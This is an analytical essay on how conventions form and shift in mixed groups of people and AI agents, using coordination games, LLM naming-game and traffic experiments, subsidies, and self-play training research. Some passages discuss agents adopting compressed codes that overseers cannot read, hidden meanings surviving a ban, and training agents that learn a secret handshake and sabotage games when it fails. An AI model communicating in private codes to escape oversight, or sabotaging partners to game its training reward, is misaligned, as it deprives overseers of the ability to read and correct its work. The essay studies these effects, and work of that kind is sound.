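Chen and colleagues paid players for similarity alone, so any shared description would have worked equally well. By that standard, the groups with three agents and those with 18 did about equally well, and better than the groups in between. Less agreement can be useful where variety matters. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes chains of AI agents that became more alike as they rewrote one another's stories, while mixed networks of people and AI overtook them in diversity.

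In Jones and colleagues' experiment, players had to find the right figure. By the end, GPT-5 pairs were right 6 percentage points more often than human pairs, but used about 50 more words per description. Their convention is more efficient only if saving a word is worth less than about 0.12% of the value of a correct choice. An LLM that isn't penalized for length has no reason to shorten its messages. The roles are reversed in Game 2, where agents prefer the compressed format because their operators pay for length.

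Short human descriptions are not necessarily easier for others to understand. "Ice skater" works for two people who have already agreed on what it refers to, but a newcomer may not see the resemblance. Zeng and colleagues cite older experiments in which people who overheard such conversations identified the objects less accurately than the partners did. A long geometric description gives an outsider more information but takes longer to read.

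The geometric sentences in the groups of 24 are harder to judge. Anyone who knows English can read them, but nobody in the experiment had to pick out the figure they described. Every tangram consists of five triangles, a square and a parallelogram, so a sentence that mentions triangles and a square could fit almost any of them. Its similarity score may also be high just because other sentences use the same words. Chen and colleagues argue from earlier research that comparisons are easier to remember and to pass on to new members, but they did not test this with newcomers.

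The two successful groups differed most clearly in whose convention won. With three agents, people kept their own kind of description. With 18, they adopted the agents' kind, and they agreed with the final description significantly less than people in the three-agent group did. They also tended to see it as more AI-led, though that difference fell just short of significance. Players agreed with one another almost equally strongly in both groups, so measuring only that agreement would have missed these differences.

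### The resemblance to Game 2

In the study by Chen and colleagues, people's descriptions prevailed when agents made up 12.5% of the population, agreement was weak at 33.3% and 50%, and the agents' descriptions prevailed at 75%. These three regimes look much like the ranges in Game 2, where separate formats can persist only while agents make up between a third and three quarters of the population.

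The match is partly luck, since different payoffs in Game 2 would have moved the thresholds. Two of the four mixed groups, those with 8 and 18 agents out of 24, are exactly on a threshold. If players don't count themselves, Game 2 predicts that the agents in the group with 8 would give up their own format, but that group agreed least of all.

More importantly, the experiment lacks the opposed payoffs that produce the middle range in Game 2. Chen and colleagues rewarded everyone for similarity, whichever description they used. If players had to choose between comparisons and geometry for equal rewards, both sides would switch at one half, and separation could last only in an evenly divided group. The weak agreement with eight agents must therefore have another cause. The players may have needed more than 40 rounds, or partial matches may have scored well enough that players had little reason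 to seek closer ones.

The experiment and Game 2 both use random pairing, which limits both because separate conventions survive more easily on some networks than in a well-mixed group.

A proper test would run many groups at each share of agents and pay the two sides differently for each kind of description. If people earned more for matching on a comparison, for example, Game 2 predicts that it would take a larger share of agents to make them give up comparisons. Chen and colleagues' experiment varied the share of agents but kept the payoffs fixed, so it can't show whether the boundaries move this way.

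## How long a convention lasts and what displaces it

The groups in Chen and colleagues' experiment played for 40 rounds, and those in Lim and Neary's played for 200. Stochastic stability describes behavior over runs that may be millions of times longer. So even if rare errors would eventually end a convention, it can outlast any experiment and probably the software its users run.

Real conventions often last a long time and then change quickly. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of footbinding in China. The government began trying to abolish it in 1665, but the vast majority of women in northern rural counties still had bound feet at the start of the 20th century. The practice then disappeared in about 30 years. Spanish writers switched from "solo" to "sólo" late in the 19th century and switched back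 in the 2010s. Ye and Zino compare such conventions to metastable states, which persist for a long time but not forever.

### The wait in Game 1

In Game 1 with 24 players, it takes 8 errors to leave the compressed convention and 16 to leave the plain one. The errors don't have to come in consecutive rounds, but players who have erred usually return to the convention when they next reconsider, so errors have to build up faster than players correct them. We can calculate the average time it takes to leave a convention by adding up the expected time to get from each number of deviating players to the next.

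| Chance of error | Wait to leave all-compressed | Wait to leave all-plain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 114,000 |
| 10% | 145 | 2.4 billion |
| 5% | 12,000 | 91 trillion |

The figures are the average number of times each player reconsiders its format before the group reaches a point where it could settle on either convention. If everyone writes one note a day and errs 10% of the time, the compressed convention lasts about five months and the plain one more than six million years. At an error rate of 5%, even the compressed convention lasts about 33 years.

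Rarer errors make the long-run prediction more certain but slower to come true. According to Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, the wait grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε raised to the number of errors needed, where ε is the error rate. When everyone meets everyone, that number grows with group size. With 48 players and a 10% error rate, leaving the compressed convention takes 16 errors, and the wait is about 12,000 reconsiderations per player instead of 145.

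Mailath and colleagues gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider its layout inefficient, but it has so many users that independent errors are very unlikely to displace it in any reasonable time. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what a large population does if its members meet at random. A large organisation that starts with compressed notes may therefore keep them indefinitely, even though errors favour plain ones in the long run.

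### Contagion between neighbours

Ellison also showed that the wait can be much shorter when people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 24 players in Game 1 sit in a ring and exchange notes only with their two neighbours. Everyone uses code until one player writes plainly by mistake. Each of that player's neighbours now has one partner who writes plainly and one who uses code, so plain, the risk-dominant format, is their best reply. If a neighbour reconsiders before the first player goes back to code, it switches to plain. Plain is then the best reply for both plain writers, because each has the other as a partner, and for the players next to them, who now have the same reason to switch.

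One error is often enough to start the spread, and two errors by adjacent players start it even if nobody else errs. At a 1% error rate, the plain convention takes over the ring after each player has reconsidered fewer than 20 times on average. The size of the ring hardly affects how long this takes, because a larger ring has more places where the spread can start. If every player met every other player, it would take about 2 billion reconsiderations per player just to reach the tipping point.

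Moving from the plain convention to the compressed one is still hard. A plain writer on the ring switches to code only if both neighbours use it, so at least 12 errors are needed. In Weidenholzer's general version, where each player has k neighbours on each side, k adjacent players can start the spread of the risk-dominant convention, while the number of errors needed to end it grows with the population. For large enough populations, this difference also answers much of Bergin and Lipman's objection that the outcome depends on how error rates vary, because a few errors can still end the compressed convention even if players err much less often under it.

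Small neighbourhoods therefore protect human-legible notes in Game 1, but only because plain notes still have some value to a code user. If the code users' interface rejected free text, a player with one neighbour of each kind would earn 2.5 from code and 2 from plain notes, so code would spread around the ring.

### Quick change in large groups

*Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) shows that change can be quick even without local interaction, when everyone meets everyone, provided that noise is fairly small but not extremely small. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) describes their definition of fast: the average number of revisions per player before half the population has switched stays below a fixed limit, however large the population is.

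Logit errors can have this effect in Game 1. Suppose a large group uses code. Each plain note slightly lowers the others' payoff from code, so they write plainly more often, which lowers it further. If players initially err more than about 4.3% of the time, this feedback moves the whole group to plain without a rare coincidence. At an initial error rate of 10%, half the group writes plainly after about four reconsiderations per player. If errors were just as frequent but all equally likely, the wait for the group to switch would grow without limit as the group grew.

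Change is also faster when players look at only a few past choices. Suppose an AI agent reads two randomly chosen notes from a log and picks the format that would have done best against them. If either note is plain, the agent writes plainly. When 1% of notes are plain, nearly 2% of the agents who reconsider will write plainly, and the share keeps growing. Kreindler and Young proved a similar result for samples of three or more with logit errors. Change is fast at any noise level if the payoff from matching on the new convention is high enough that one adopter in the sample makes it the better choice. With samples of three, that payoff has to be more than twice the payoff from matching on the old convention.

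Later work extended these results to networks. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, derived bounds on the wait that don't depend on the network's structure or size, as long as the new convention has a high enough payoff and responses are noisy enough. These bounds apply to choices between two options on regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* gives an upper bound for networks of any shape, with several innovations competing at once. The more general bound is useful in organisations where people and agents come and go, because nobody may know exactly who deals with whom.

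In Game 1, these shortcuts help plain notes replace code, but not the reverse. Imitation, however, can help code replace plain notes. Weidenholzer reports Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo's finding that players who meet at random and copy whoever has been most successful end up with the payoff-dominant convention. In Game 1, two players who try code by mistake and happen to meet get 5 each, which is more than any plain writer gets, so others who see their scores will copy them.

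### Committed minorities

A committed minority can displace a convention without waiting for errors to coincide, because its members never switch back. In Game 1, eight committed plain writers are enough to make the other 16 players give up code, and 16 committed code users are enough to make the other eight give up plain. Smaller minorities still shorten the wait. At a 10% error rate, four committed plain writers shorten the time it takes to leave the compressed convention from 145 reconsiderations per player to about 5, and eight committed code users shorten the time it takes to leave the plain convention from 2.4 billion to about 3,000.

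In 2018, Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention in groups of people. They planted participants who always used an alternative, and found a tipping point when these participants made up about 25% of the group. According to Ashery and colleagues, estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. Observations outside the laboratory vary more widely, from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to between 30% and 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

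The tipping point can be as low as 25% because people see only their own encounters, and some of them will meet the minority several times in a row by chance. If players chose the best reply to the whole group, they would switch only when half of it used the new name, since all names in the game earn the same reward. Suppose everyone in a large population except the committed minority follows the majority of their last five encounters. The minority then needs to be only about 17% of the population to displace the convention. With a record of 11 encounters, it needs to be about 24%, and the figure approaches 50% as the record gets longer.

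Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on LLM agents playing the naming game with two names. Every agent began with a memory full of successful matches on the established name, usually from its last five encounters. The researchers then added agents that always used the other name. The share of these committed agents needed to displace the established name ranged from 2% to 67%, whereas it would be somewhere near 17% if LLM agents simply followed the majority of what they remembered. The lowest figure, from Llama 3, amounts to a single agent in a group of 48. At the highest, from Llama 2, the committed agents were a majority.

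The tipping point was also higher when the established name was the one groups tended to reach when starting with empty memories. With Llama 3.1, the group abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues attribute these differences to how often agents deviate from each convention. The collective bias that helps a name become established can therefore also help it last.

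For most of the models, the researchers counted a minority as successful only if the group switched within 30 rounds. Some of the minorities that failed might have succeeded if given more time. The waits in Game 1 show how much the time limit can matter.

### Where the committed players are

In these experiments, any player could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* instead places Flint and colleagues' simulated agents in networks of 1,000 to 100,000. In the sparsest network, each agent has four fixed neighbours. Other networks include hubs, which are agents with far more connections than most.

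Groups that started with empty memories usually took longer to reach consensus when their networks were sparse. The largest slowdown was about twelvefold, for agents running on Qwen's QwQ-32B and choosing between "she" and "he". When each QwQ-32B agent had 16 neighbours instead of four, consensus on any word pair took at most 1.8 times as long as in a fully connected population. Some Llama groups, however, reached consensus faster on sparse networks.

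This is consistent with Ellison's finding that local interaction speeds up change, because in Ellison's model one convention is risk-dominant and can spread from a small cluster. In the naming game, all names have the same payoff, so a player between two clusters gains nothing by preferring one cluster's name over the other's. Clusters that agree internally on different names can therefore coexist for a long time. In a human experiment that the study cites, a shared convention emerged when everyone could meet but not when people were arranged in a line or had four randomly chosen neighbours.

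The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. In one exception, large fully connected groups of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he", but most groups with four neighbours per agent settled on "he". Networks without large hubs helped Llama agents agree on "young" or "old", which large fully connected groups had failed to do. They did not help when the simulation kept reshuffling the neighbours.

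The study then measured the smallest share of committed agents that could overturn an established word in at least half the runs, in a population of 10,000. On the network with the largest hubs, the median was 3% if the committed agents were the hubs, 16% if they were randomly chosen and 35% if they had the fewest connections. Hubs are so effective because they take part in many more encounters. In that network, the most connected agents averaged 55 neighbours and the least connected about four.

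For randomly placed minorities, a sparse network made most conventions easier to overturn, but this depended on the model.

| Model | Favoured word, all connected | Favoured word, four neighbours | Other word, all connected | Other word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

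The percentages are medians over the word pairs, excluding cases in which the established word collapsed without any committed agents. The "favoured" word is the one that fully connected groups running on that model preferred. The simulations contain no people, but a convention between people and agents could be equally uneven, with the hubs being a few shared assistants or managers who exchange notes with everyone.

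### A lasting pattern that is not an equilibrium

A group can also get stuck in a pattern that its members have good reason to leave. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found this in a game with two identical roads, described in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. A road takes 20 minutes when it is empty and 100 minutes when everyone is on it. If the players split evenly, each trip takes 60 minutes and nobody gains by switching alone. Players do best by choosing differently from the others, so this isn't a coordination game as defined earlier.

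In the main experiment, each group had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Each agent saw the roads it had taken and its travel times for the last five days, and a daily traffic message that varied between groups. When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a one-sentence warning that the road might become congested because many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to it, the average rose to 95 minutes.

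Nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. In one run, 89% of their stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would have needed only 26.4. The few agents that tried the empty road usually went back the next day, despite their short trip.

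All ten groups that received the warning were still stuck after 100 rounds. The pattern persisted because the agents shared a choice rule and a message triggered it every day. The theory of rare errors can't explain this, because the pattern wasn't an equilibrium, and a single best reply would have been enough to leave it without any error. Explicit agreement can't explain it either, because the agents didn't communicate.

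The pattern broke after Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times for both roads, starting in round 31. Almost every agent moved to the emptier road at once, so that road became the crowded one. Trips then averaged 67 to 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50, down from 92 before the change. The new message removed the warning and added numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. When the researchers kept the warning and added the numbers, groups still averaged 86 minutes.

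Warning only some agents worked better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when everyone received the travel times, 95 when everyone received the tip and warning, and 65 when five agents received the warning and the other 15 received the times. The two sets tended to choose different roads, which this game rewards.

The effect depended on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents avoid the emptier road more, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes to their trips and no group got stuck. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning and didn't get stuck either. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five in which agents received the tip without the warning. Luna may have anticipated the other agents' reaction without being told,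 so more capable models won't necessarily escape such patterns.

People played the same game in groups of 20 and averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. They differed more from one another than the agents did, and some consistently took the advertised road while others consistently avoided it. Ezaki and colleagues then had people and GPT-5.4 mini agents play together and gave every player both the tip and the warning.

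| AI agents | People | Average for people | Average for agents | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

In groups with 15 agents, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and by the last ten rounds they chose it 95% of the time. They didn't need to know how many agents there were. When asked at the end, participants estimated on average that 63% to 69% of players were AI, whether the actual share was 25%, 50% or 75%. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents' trip takes 80 minutes and the people's takes 40, so people were close to the best they could do. An agent that switched to the people's road would have needed only 44 minutes.

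On the roads, the agents' failure to adapt helped the people, who gain by doing the opposite of what the agents do and can easily take advantage of predictable agents. In Game 2, by contrast, agents that never adapt can pull humans towards their own format, because a human who wants a match has to follow them. The people's advantage on the roads isn't visible in the group average, which at 71 minutes is much better than the roughly 96 minutes of groups made up only of agents.

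Each composition had eight groups, and in every set of three, the imbalance between the roads grew with the number of agents. But the groups recruited at the same time may not have been fully independent, and recruitment order was related to group composition. The prompt also included an instruction to think about how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged the behaviour that trapped the agents.

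### When people stop checking AI work

People can also get stuck at one level of reliance on AI. In Hila (2026), *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, users choose among five strategies: arguing with AI output, developing it jointly with the AI system, auditing it before use, checking it only when the stakes are high, or accepting it by default. Their choices shift with how much they trust the system, the errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Users who care most about how much they produce tend to settle on accepting AI output by default, partly because fluent answers make errors harder to notice.

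Hila argues that these individual choices can add up to "delegation lock-in", in which people who would prefer to check stop doing so because they can't keep up with those who don't. The payoff from delegating is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort that delegating takes and r is the benefit from each additional person who works the same way. Hila expects quality to fall once delegation is widespread, because errors spread and people become worse at detecting them. Delegating can still be attractive because it takes little effort and others do it too.

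Hila gives no numbers, but an example shows that the formula allows two kinds of lock-in. Suppose the quality of delegated work falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as n, the share of people who delegate, rises from 0 to 1, and delegating takes one unit of effort. Checked work has a quality of 0.9 and takes two units. Suppose also that people who check benefit from one another in the same way as people who delegate.

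If r is 0.2, delegating always yields 0.15 more than checking, whatever the others do. Everyone therefore delegates and gets 0.6, although they would get 0.65 if everyone checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game Hila uses to model the conflict between responsible use and delegation. Universal delegation isn't a convention here, because the alternative, universal checking, wouldn't last. A committed minority of checkers could not switch the group to checking, since the others would still do better by delegating.

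If r is 0.5, the same formula gives a coordination game. Everyone gets 0.95 if they all check and 0.9 if they all delegate, and in either case no one gains by switching alone. Checking is the more efficient convention, but it is much easier to lose than to restore. Once more than a quarter of people delegate, the rest do better by delegating too, while restoring checking would require more than three quarters of people to check.

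Hila also describes outcomes in which checking survives. A minority may keep checking because they value accuracy or understanding, or institutions may require people to disclose AI use and document their sources. Lock-in may also end on its own if undetected errors accumulate and nobody can tell good work from bad. The model doesn't predict when this would happen, and Hila doesn't test the model against data.

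## How a designer can influence which convention wins

Someone who controls part of a mixed group can often move the whole group out of a convention it has drifted into. For example, an employer can pay people to write notes in a particular format, and the maker of an AI agent can train it to prefer that format. These methods can fail, or move the group away from the intended convention.

### Paying for compressed notes

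Suppose everyone in Game 1 writes plainly and a designer wants the group to use the compressed format, which would give each player 5 instead of 4. The designer pays t for every compressed note. If a share x of the others use the format, a compressed note earns 5x + t on average and a plain one earns 4 − x, so compressing is the better reply once x exceeds (4 − t)/6.

When t is above 1, that share is below one half, so the compressed convention is risk-dominant as well as efficient. When t is above 4, the compressed format is better whatever the others do, and players abandon plain notes even if nobody makes an error. With smaller subsidies, the switch still needs errors to start it. The counts below are for 24 players.

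| Subsidy per compressed note | Share of code users needed | Errors to leave all-plain | Errors to leave all-compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 17% | 4 | 20 |

At a 10% error rate, a subsidy of 2 cuts the time the group takes to leave all-plain from 2.4 billion reconsiderations per player to about 145. But a small subsidy can cost more than a large one. If players write one note each time they reconsider, about a tenth of the notes during this wait are compressed by mistake. The designer pays the subsidy on each of these, which comes to about 29 per player before the group switches. A subsidy just above 4 costs about 4 per player, because everyone switches at the first opportunity.

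The designer can stop paying once more than 2/3 of the others use code, because code is then the best reply even without a subsidy. In a group of 24, this takes 17 code users. The subsidy does not make the convention more secure, and eight errors can still end it. If players err often, the designer may soon have to pay again.

The designer could also pay only for some compressed notes.

| What the designer pays t for | Share of code users needed | Compressed is risk-dominant when | Payment once everyone uses code |
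|---|---|---|---|
| Every compressed note | (4 − t)/6 | t is above 1 | t per note |
| Compressed notes to a code user | 4/(6 + t) | t is above 2 | t per note |
| Compressed notes to a plain writer | (4 − t)/(6 − t) | t is above 2 | Nothing |

One advantage of compensating players whose compressed notes go to plain writers is that the payments end by themselves. A tool that lets plain writers decode these notes would have the same effect, because notes that were worthless would become partly useful.

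Experiments with people partly support temporary subsidies. Brandts and Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, let groups settle on an inefficient outcome and then raised the reward for coordinating on higher effort. Coordination improved, and later cuts in the reward had little effect. Large increases worked no better than small ones, whereas the size of the payment matters a great deal in Game 1. People may have taken any increase as a cue to change together. But in some other experiments with similar games, groups slipped back when a temporary reward ended.

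A cue can work without costing money. The Barcelona School of Economics describes an experiment in which a new manager took over a group whose output depended on its least hard-working member. The manager could either give employees more of the surplus or talk to them, and talking worked much better. In Game 1, an announcement that everyone will use code from Monday leaves the payoffs unchanged, but anyone who expects the others to comply does best by complying too. The announcement fails if too many people doubt that the others will comply.

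### Keeping notes readable

Suppose the designer wants to protect the plain convention because overseers need to read the notes. The designer can pay players s for each plain note or fine them s for each compressed one. Either policy raises the threshold, so that code is the better choice only when more than (4 + s)/6 of players use it. If s is above 2, a player does better by writing plainly even when everyone else uses code, so the compressed convention cannot last.

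In Game 1, players who switch together threaten plain notes more than independent errors do. An operator that runs 20 of the 24 players raises their average payoff from 4 to 4.13 by moving them all to code, so a payment of 0.14 per plain note is enough to remove the incentive. An operator that runs all 24 would raise their average payoff to 5, so the payment would have to be above 1.

The auditor in the earlier example gains 3 from each pair that writes plainly, so it could give each player up to 1.5 without losing overall. That is enough to deter even an operator that runs the whole group. If the auditor gained less than 2 from each pair, it could not deter such an operator without a loss, but code would then be better overall, even counting the auditor's benefit.

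Payments for plain notes may have to be permanent, because without them a large enough operator always gains by switching to code when everyone writes plainly. The designer can stop subsidising code once everyone uses it, since no group of players would then gain by abandoning it together.

In Game 2, a temporary payment could end a harmful separation in which 12 humans write plainly and 12 agents use code. Paying the agents' operators 0.44 per meeting if their agents write plainly makes plain writing the agents' better reply. Getting the humans to use code would take a payment of 0.92 per meeting. The payments to operators can stop once everyone writes plainly. The humans could fund them, since the humans' average payoff rises from 1.43 to 3.

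Fines and bans work only if the designer can recognise a code. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures hidden meaning in Hanabi, where players rely on hints about their own cards. Its "convention gap" is how often a play should fail if the hints mean only what the rules say, minus how often it does fail. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for agents trained to read hints literally, about 22 for the agents that relied most on conventions and 26 for people. The measure is imperfect, because a partner who chooses helpful hints also produces a gap.

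Fukushima and Puphal then stopped the trained agents from playing cards in one of the situations where conventions mattered most. The score fell little more than when they blocked equally frequent plays at random, partly because the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking plays in several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each separately added up to 0.77. If note formats behave the same way, banning one code may shift its meaning into another code, or into English phrases with private meanings.

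### AI agents that never switch

A designer can also add agents that keep to one action. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, model a large population with y agents for every human. The agents cooperate with a fixed probability φ, while the humans move towards whichever action earns more. If a share ρ of the humans cooperate, the share of the whole population that cooperates is

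(ρ + yφ)/(1 + y)

In a stag hunt, humans do better by cooperating once the share of the population that cooperates passes a threshold. Enough agents that always cooperate can push the share past that threshold on their own, and every human then learns to cooperate, whatever the starting point. In one example, this happens when agents make up a third of the population. For Game 1, the formula gives the same shares of committed players as before, two thirds for code and one third for plain writing.

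Cooperative agents have the opposite effect in the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Each driver therefore does best to cooperate, by shovelling, only when the other doesn't. In Guo and colleagues' example, 71% of humans cooperate when there are no agents. If the designer adds agents that always cooperate, fewer humans cooperate, and none do once agents make up 71% of the population. If the agents never cooperate, every human cooperates once agents make up 29% of the population.

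Guo and colleagues conclude that uncooperative agents can promote human cooperation. But the share of the whole population that cooperates is still 71% at that point, with humans doing all the cooperating, and adding more such agents lowers it. The same could happen when people and agents divide up work. If agents never write the documentation, people have to, whereas people may stop writing it if agents always do.

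In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the others do, so fixed agents don't change what humans end up doing. But if people copy others without paying much attention to payoffs, cooperative agents help in all three games because they give people more cooperators to copy. An agent's position also matters. In a simulated network, ten agents in the best-connected positions could raise cooperation considerably, while ten in random positions had little effect.

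Some evidence also comes from two experiments with people that Han and colleagues cite. In one, a few bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate on a network. In the other, players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more selfish people.

One objection is that people may exploit machines they expect to cooperate. Guo and colleagues assume that humans treat agents and people alike, but they cite studies in which people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a machine. They also cite a network experiment in which agents still promoted cooperation after people knew what they were. The objection applies mainly to games like the snowdrift game, in which a player gains by letting a cooperative partner do the work. In Game 1, a player can't exploit a committed code user, because writing plainly to one earns 3 instead of 5. In Game 2, people can more easily exploit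 an agent that always switches to its partner's format, because they lose nothing by insisting on plain notes.

### Generous agents and strict ones

A designer may need fewer agents if the agents respond to how others behave. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a receiver accepts or rejects it. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers in the model offer either 50% or 10%. Receivers either insist on 50% or accept both offers. There are 100 humans in each role, and they tend to copy more successful players in the same role.

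"Samaritan" agents always offer half as proposers and always insist on half as receivers. When people nearly always copy whoever earns more, about 58 Samaritan receivers are enough to make fairness the long-run outcome, but Samaritan proposers don't have this effect at all. Samaritan receivers make low offers less profitable, whereas Samaritan proposers give half even to receivers who would accept 10%, so those receivers have no reason to become stricter.

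"Discriminatory" proposers offer half only to receivers who would reject anything less, and 10% to everyone else. Receivers therefore earn more by insisting on half, and about eight of these proposers are enough. Song and colleagues assume that the proposers know every receiver's threshold in advance, but real agents would have to infer the thresholds and would make some mistakes.

The numbers 58 and 8 are too low to use as targets. With 58 strict receivers, a low offer still earns a proposer 0.57 on average if all the human receivers accept it, compared with 0.5 for a fair offer. Fair offers become the best reply only with more than 80 strict receivers. The corresponding number for Discriminatory proposers is more than 25. The figures of 58 and 8 describe a very long run in which changes of strategy are extremely rare. By the model's formulas, the chance that one fair proposer's behaviour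 spreads to all 100 human proposers when there are 58 strict receivers is about 1 in 10^299. By either standard, fewer Discriminatory proposers than strict receivers are needed.

Song and colleagues also varied the payoffs, the strength of imitation and the number of agents. Fairness prevailed almost completely in about 88% of the combinations with Samaritans and 50% of those with Discriminatory agents. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the Samaritan combinations included up to 100 agents in each role, while Discriminatory agents were only proposers. When imitation is weak, a single Samaritan receiver can be enough for fairness to prevail, because people often copy it and it never copies them.

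An agent that returns any handover note a person couldn't read is equivalent to a strict receiver. An agent that writes plainly but accepts every note is more like a generous proposer, and gives code users little reason to change.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Suppose one copy happens to pass onions from the right in a cooking game. The other copy learns to wait there, which makes passing from that side more successful and strengthens the habit. Another training run may settle on the left. Each pair plays well together, but a player from one pair may fail completely with a player from the other.

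Self-play agents can score far lower with new partners than with the partners they trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one kitchen in the game Overcooked V2, self-play agents scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with partners from other runs of the same method. Researchers call a score with separately trained partners a cross-play score, and success with partners an agent has never met "zero-shot coordination".

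One response, called other-play, shuffles options that are equivalent in the game, so that agents can't rely on arbitrary differences between them. But this can leave the agents with no way to choose the same one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tries to solve this by letting agents observe where their partners' attention is.

### Training on observed play

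If a group already has a convention, a designer can train the agent on examples of it. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) train agents by self-play, rewarding them both for doing well in the game and for matching recorded behaviour. In one of their games, ten simulated drivers must reach their destinations without colliding. Agents trained in separate self-play runs learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. Twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to get a new agent to drive on the same side as the group it would join. An agent trained only to imitate those twenty actions, without self-play, did not drive well.

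The method also worked for a small language in which a speaker used a different one of 20 symbols to name each of three landmarks. This allows 6,840 codes, so a listener trained separately has almost no chance of learning the right one by luck.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's stag hunt is closest to Game 1. Two agents each got 5 if they reached a stag together, and an agent got 1 for reaching a plant alone. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt stag together. To create partners that hunted stag, the researchers temporarily removed the reward for plants and added a small one for hunting alone, in effect a subsidy. New agents trained with the original payoffs often learned to hunt after seeing a moderate amount of these partners' play. A designer could therefore use a subsidy once, record the resulting play and train later agents on the recording.

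A theorem explains why recordings help in games where repeated best replies always converge and a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner does. In these games, setting an agent's starting behaviour to match recorded actions never shrinks the convention's basin of attraction, and some recordings enlarge it. But an agent that must always follow the recording can create a new equilibrium. For example, if one of five players must always choose A, the other four can settle on B. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest letting the imitation reward fade during training, although a constant reward caused no problems in their experiments.

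The method reproduces whatever convention is in the data, good or bad. It also assumes that the convention is stable and that everyone wants to match, so it doesn't resolve a conflict like the one in Game 2.

### Training with many partners

A developer who doesn't know which convention an agent's future partners will use can expose the agent to several. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) create these conventions one after another. Each new pair of agents has to score well together but badly when matched with the most compatible earlier pair. A low score between pairs, called low cross-play, means that the new convention is different in substance and not a superficial variation on an earlier one.

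This creates an incentive for agents to cheat by learning a "handshake", such as putting a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, and sabotaging the game if the partner doesn't respond correctly. Their cross-play score is then low even if the rest of their strategy is not new. In a test where two agents moved along a line, this training led agents to step off the line and end the game in 16% of cross-play games.

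Sarkar and colleagues discourage this sabotage with mixed-play. A game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches without warning to self-play, where agents are rewarded for a high score. An agent that sabotages a game after a failed handshake risks ruining one it should be trying to win. With the right weight on mixed-play, agents on the line stopped stepping off and got a perfect score with their own partners.

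Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent on the whole set of conventions and had 25 people play Overcooked with it and with three alternatives. These are the average scores in a kitchen where players easily get in each other's way.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained with cross-play and mixed-play | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| Agent trained with cross-play only | 2.48 |
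| Agent trained for variety in actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the same convention as the self-play agent, but that agent still did worst. No one followed a single convention throughout, so the best agent seems to have gained as much from handling deviations as from knowing several conventions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent trained with many partners can raise its average score while remaining unable to work with some of them. Their method keeps adjusting the training towards the partners the agent struggles to work with, and people in a study with 130 participants preferred the resulting agent.

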